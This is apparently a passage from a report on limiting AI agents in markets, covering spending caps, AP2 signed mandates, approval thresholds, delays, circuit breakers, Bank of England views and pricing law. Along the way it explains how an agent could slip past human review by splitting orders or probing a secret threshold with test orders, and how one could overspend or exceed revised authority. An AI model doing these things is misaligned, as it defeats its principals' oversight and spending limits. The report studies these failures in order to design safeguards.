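Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing, but this does not show that any of them colludes. To find out whether prices rise in real markets as they do in the laboratory, researchers would need data like the German petrol prices and a record of which model each seller used and when the seller began using it.

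## Limits on speed, authority and market conduct, 2025 to 2026

The map publisher can cap its own agent's spending in an afternoon, but it can't make its suppliers' agents compete on price. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues therefore sort controls by who can apply them.

An organisation that runs every agent in a system can set their permissions, read all their logs and shut any of them down. When several organisations share rules, as on an online marketplace, a contract binds them, and shared technical systems such as common message formats and a joint log help to enforce it. On an open network, a company can give its agent a narrow task and few tools, or let it deal more freely with agents that have voluntarily adopted the same standards.

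The setting determines who can impose each limit:

| Limit | One organisation | Shared rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on messages or spending | sets it for every agent | the platform enforces agreed quotas | each company caps its own agents |
| Approval by a person | decides which actions need it | the contract can require it | each company decides for itself |
| Delay or right to cancel | holds back its agents' actions | the platform applies it to both sides | both sides have to agree |
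| Halt to joint activity | switches its agents off | the platform pauses trading | nobody can halt every platform |

A company can leave the first of these settings without noticing. If it builds a service for human customers and one of them sends an agent, the system contains an agent that the company doesn't control.

### Caps on messages and spending

A cap is a counter in ordinary code that blocks the next message or payment once a total reaches its limit. It stops endless loops and runaway spending, but only if it counts everything that one principal's agents do. If each of the publisher's agents may spend 500 euros and one of them creates 20 helpers with the same limit, the helpers can spend 10,000 euros between them. Reid and colleagues list caps on the number of agents as a further control, along with fixed lifespans, so that helpers don't keep running after the agent that created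 them has stopped.

On an open network, one person can also register many agents. Security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. A cap of 100 messages a day per agent would let the average person on Moltbook send 8,800. A cap on an open network therefore requires a reliable way to tell which agents belong to the same principal.

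Caps can also end useful negotiations. In Struski and colleagues' double auction, GPT-5.4 agents might have completed more trades with more turns, whereas the agents in Liang and Xu's two-party negotiations usually reached agreement long before their limit. A cap that hardly affects bargaining between two agents may therefore be too tight for a market with many traders.

### One purchase with signed mandates

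A spending cap limits the total but doesn't show a supplier or a bank what the publisher has authorised. Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, does this with signed mandates. AP2's *Flow Examples* include a purchase that an agent completes while its user is away. For the photographs, it would work like this:

1. An employee asks the publisher's agent to buy 20 aerial photographs for at most 500 euros by Friday. The agent drafts two open mandates with these conditions, one for the order and one for the payment.
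2. A trusted screen, which runs without a language model, shows the conditions to the employee. The employee confirms with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates with the employee's key. The mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The employee leaves. The agent negotiates with a supplier, which signs a final order for 20 photographs at 450 euros.
4. The agent creates two closed mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's order, which links them to it.
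5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the publisher's bank. The bank checks that 450 euros is within the limit and issues a token for this payment.
6. The agent sends the token and the order mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks them against its order and the employee's conditions, then asks its payment processor for the money.
7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

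According to the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 can work with, there are two mandates because the order mandate protects the business, by proving what the buyer agreed to, while the payment mandate protects the buyer's funds.

AP2 fills some of the gaps in A2A. The supplier has to sign its final order, so it can't later deny the price. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires ordinary code to carry out every check, even if the bank or the supplier uses a language model for other work. So a persuasive message can't make the bank's software ignore the 500-euro limit.

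If the supplier or the bank can't decide whether an order meets a condition, it returns an error and the employee has to approve the exact order. This will happen often if the conditions are vague, because each new type of condition needs a precise procedure for evaluating it.

The security adds little time to the ten-second purchase. The exchanges with the bank and the payment processor add four messages, or 0.2 s at 50 ms each.

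AP2 is weaker against overspending. It forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but it relies on the agent to follow this rule. A faulty agent could overspend by showing the same mandate to two suppliers, though the bank could notice if both payments went through it.

Authority can also change during a negotiation. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company allows its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realizes the limit was a mistake and halves it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A signed mandate alone would not prevent this. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task, which limits how long an outdated mandate can be used.

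Version 0.2 of AP2 does not specify how to settle disputes, although the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence. It also does not let one shopping agent pass its mandate to another, so it does not yet cover purchases that go through a chain of agents. According to AP2, work on the standard will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

### Approval above a threshold

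A company can require a person to approve an agent's commitment before it takes effect. This works only if people can keep up. Suppose a company's agents make 600 commitments an hour and a reviewer can check 20. Checking all of them would take 30 reviewers. If every commitment had to wait for a single reviewer, 4,640 would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, and the reviewer would need another 29 working days to check them.

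If the reviewer picks commitments at random, an incorrect one has only a 3.3% chance of being checked. The company therefore needs a rule that selects the most important ones. Suppose that 580 of the 600 commitments are for 50 euros and 20 are for 5,000 euros. With a threshold of 1,000 euros, the reviewer checks only the 20 large ones, which account for 78% of the money.

The rule also limits how fast the agents can work. If it selects a share p of all commitments, one reviewer can support at most 20/p commitments an hour, which is about 600 at 3.3% and 200 at 10%. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents that exceed it.

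A threshold based on value misses small errors that occur many times. If all 580 small orders go to the wrong address, 29,000 euros is at risk and the reviewer sees none of them. An agent can also avoid review by splitting an order for 5,000 euros into five orders of 1,000. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it has learned that small orders go through faster. Adding up each day's orders to the same supplier before applying the threshold would catch this, but not orders split among several suppliers.

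Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection. If it is between 0 and 1,024 euros, an agent can find it to within one euro by placing ten test orders, each of which halves the remaining range. Random checks below the threshold are harder to avoid, but they use up some of the reviewer's 20 places.

People also check less carefully when they approve one request after another. They come to trust the software, or approve out of habit. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by planting known errors in their work. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 70%. If only half of all serious errors meet the threshold for review, the procedure stops 35% of them.

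### Delays and rights to cancel

A platform can make an accepted offer binding only after a waiting period. If an agent orders aerial photographs of the wrong Newport, an employee who notices the mistake can then stop the order before the aircraft takes off. A right to cancel is similar, but the deal is binding at once and a party can undo it within a fixed time.

A delay gives people more time but does not increase the number of orders they can check per hour. If 600 orders arrive each hour and each is held for an hour, 600 are always waiting, and the reviewer still clears only 20 an hour. The delay is most useful when a program can flag suspicious orders or when someone outside the company is likely to complain.

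Waiting periods also add up along a chain. If the supplier waits an hour for the publisher's order to become final before booking an aircraft, and the aircraft's owner waits another hour before hiring a pilot, the flight can go ahead only after two hours.

Buyers who can cancel for free have a reason to accept an offer and keep looking for a cheaper one. If buyers cancel 10% of orders and each cancellation costs the supplier 1,000 euros of other work, the supplier loses 100 euros per order on average and will probably raise its prices. A cancellation fee, like the penalty that Sandholm and Lesser added to the Contract Net, reduces this problem. In the EU and the UK, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but a business buyer such as the publisher has no such general right.

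Reid and colleagues also propose mandatory delays to guard against sudden rushes. In their example, many shopping agents switch to the cheapest insurer or energy company at once, that company raises its price, and the agents all move on to the next. A delay would give companies and regulators time to respond before the effects build up.

A delay between decisions and their effects can make a rush worse if nobody can see the waiting orders. Suppose an energy company can serve 2,000 new customers and raises its price once 2,000 orders have taken effect. If 500 agents a minute decide to switch to it, 2,500 will have decided before the price rises with a one-minute delay, and 32,000 with a one-hour delay. The delay calms the market only if the company can see the waiting orders and respond to them, and the agents can withdraw them.

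### Halting joint activity

A circuit breaker for agents needs a measure of their collective behavior. A platform might count how many agents switch suppliers in an hour, or check whether independent sellers change their prices in step. As the measure rises, the platform can first limit how often agents act, then pause them.

Suppose 10,000 agents shop for electricity, and each has a 5% chance of switching in any given hour. If they decide independently, about 500 will switch each hour, and the count will exceed 600 less than once in 100,000 hours. A count above 600 is therefore strong evidence that the agents are reacting to the same thing, but not that anything is wrong. A genuine price cut would have the same effect, and a pause in switching would then keep customers from cheaper electricity.

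For shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger secret so that agents can't adapt to it. If the threshold is public, traders may rush to act before a halt, as they apparently did in China in 2016. But secrecy also prevents honest sellers from planning around the rule, and they would find it hard to challenge a pause.

A platform can pause only its own market, so if the same faulty agents trade on ten platforms, the operators have to act together. Reid and colleagues find that no organisation has brought them together for this purpose, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider halt.

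### Batch clearing

Batch clearing would reduce the advantage that early proposals had in Magentic Marketplace. The marketplace would collect proposals for a fixed interval and pass them on together, rather than leaving each buyer to wait for late offers.

The market would have to clear at much longer intervals than economists have proposed for stock exchanges, because language-model agents take seconds to reply. If it clears every ten seconds, a seller who is half a second faster than another gets into an earlier batch one time in 20. With an interval of 50 seconds, this happens one time in 100, but an order waits 25 seconds on average. That delay matters little for aerial photographs but a great deal for shares.

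A stock exchange can clear a batch at one price because the shares are identical. Photographs differ in age, sharpness and coverage, so the agent still has to compare the offers and may choose badly. Batch clearing also doesn't stop sellers from all charging too much.

### Keeping agent markets partly separate

The limits so far apply to agents that trade directly in the ordinary economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose controlling how closely agent markets are connected to that economy. They call such a set of markets a sandbox economy. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it affect the outside world and vice versa.

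A completely sealed market would be useless to the publisher, which wants real photographs. In a completely open market, agents would simply take part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect this outcome unless someone intervenes, since companies are already connecting their agents with protocols such as A2A. They suggest that agents in risky sectors might first have to prove themselves in a sealed market, while others could trade more freely from the start.

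One way to make a market less permeable is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose the publisher buys its agents 5,000 credits at one euro each, and all owners together can convert at most 10,000 credits a day. If a faulty agent sets off a rush to sell a million credits, no more than 10,000 euros can leave the market on the first day, which gives a person time to investigate. But the limit can also stop companies from withdrawing money they need for legitimate reasons, and fear of this may make them convert their credits earlier.

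A separate currency can slow the spread of a crisis, but it can't isolate a market that delivers real goods. If a failure inside the market cancels the publisher's survey flight, the publisher's map will be late whatever currency the agents used. Companies that count their credits as savings would also suffer if the credits lost their value.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain for their users at great speed. People with better agents could gain a small advantage thousands of times over. As a remedy, they suggest giving every user the same amount of the agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. They concede that a more capable agent may still bid better with the same budget.

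No company can carry out such a plan alone, because a company that keeps its agents in a restricted market loses trade with everyone outside it. Each company therefore has a reason to connect, even if all would be safer with some separation. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective-action problem. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Its warning that a crash could spread relies on a comparison with the 2010 crash in share prices.

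### Lost trade and flight to other venues

Every limit prevents some good deals along with the bad ones. Suppose a one-hour delay makes 2% of trades fall through, each worth 200 euros to the two sides combined. The delay then costs an average of 4 euros per trade. If one trade in 1,000 contains an error that costs 5,000 euros, and the delay lets people catch 80% of these errors, it saves an average of 4 euros per trade. If errors were rarer or cost less, the market would be better off without the delay. The right limit therefore depends on what the agents are trading, which is an argument against one rule for all agents.

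Traders may also move to a venue without limits. A supplier that wants certainty will prefer a marketplace where deals bind at once, and buyers may follow. Simulations give some reason to doubt that voluntary restraint would last. Reid and colleagues cite work by Giorgio Piatti and co-authors in which language-model agents shared a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the agents usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have managed it sustainably.

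One reply is to attach the limits to payment instead of the marketplace. If the publisher's bank issues a payment token only for orders with a valid mandate, the rule applies to the publisher in every marketplace that accepts the bank's payments. A company could still change banks, so regulators would have to apply the same rule to all banks. Limits can also attract traders they protect, as the exchange IEX has shown with its built-in delay.

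Most evidence for these limits comes from settings without language-model agents. Researchers have capped rounds and budgets in many agent experiments, but they usually kept the caps fixed instead of comparing different ones. The case for delays, circuit breakers and batch clearing rests mainly on securities markets, although Kohli tested a breaker on simulated advisers made of equations. Evidence about tired reviewers comes largely from people who supervised other kinds of automation, and the AP2 documents specify checks but report no trials. A useful experiment would run the same agent market with and without each limit and measure the errors prevented and the trades lost.

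### The Bank of England

The Bank of England had not imposed limits on AI agents by mid-2026 but was studying whether markets would need them. In a letter published in April, it rejected criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see". Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the Bank's plan to use simulations to test for herding, in which many traders make the same move.

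In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same events could make price swings worse. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents cause this herding.

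Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments suggest that instructions influence such agents, but a firm could later change the instructions, and a regulator would have to inspect them.

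She named consent, disputes and liability as the biggest open questions in payments, and warned that competing protocols could divide the market. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how to adapt payment rules to agents.

Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the Bank had signalled a need for special AI regulation, after years of calling existing rules sufficient. Breeden's own wording was more cautious, saying that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed" without proposing a specific rule. She was firmer that human approval of every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, which is consistent with the example of the reviewer who can check 20 of 600 commitments.

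### Pricing law and liability

Competition law in the US, the EU and the UK can punish companies that use software to carry out a price-fixing agreement. In 2016, for example, the UK's competition authority fined a poster seller that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon, an agreement both kept using repricing software. Prices that stay high because sellers independently react to one another are much harder to challenge.

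Price-fixing claims under US law require proof of an agreement. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to ignore its recommendations, and the complaint did not allege that the software shared their confidential data. The Justice Department had a stronger case against RealPage because its software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its software on such data only if they are at least 12 months old.

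A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's price. It defines a common pricing algorithm broadly, as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. Courts may have to decide whether this includes a general language model that several sellers happen to use.

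The EU also prohibits "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. In 2016, its highest court considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had told travel agencies it would cap their discounts. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company can't escape liability by blaming an algorithm it controls. UK law uses similar concepts.

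None of these rules clearly covers agents that keep prices high without agreement or contact, as they did in the laboratory. A Mint columnist who once thought the law could not deal with such agents now argues that the doctrine that covers them may be too broad. A rule against all parallel high prices would punish sellers that raised prices for good reasons, such as higher fuel costs. A regulator could instead forbid specific conduct, such as giving competitors' private data to a shared pricing program, which is easier to prove than an agreement between two models.

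Liability for an agent's purchases is clearer in some respects. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of the terms. English courts ask what a reasonable person would understand from the parties' messages and conduct, so an agent's acceptance could bind the publisher even if no employee had read it.

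The EU leaves most such questions to national contract law. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. New EU rules on defective products cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation under them, for harm such as injury or damaged property, so a company could not use them to recover its losses from a bad purchase.

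A signed mandate could matter in such a dispute. If the publisher's agent orders photographs for 700 euros, the supplier may argue that it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to do so. That would be much harder to argue if the supplier had already seen the employee's signed limit of 500 euros.
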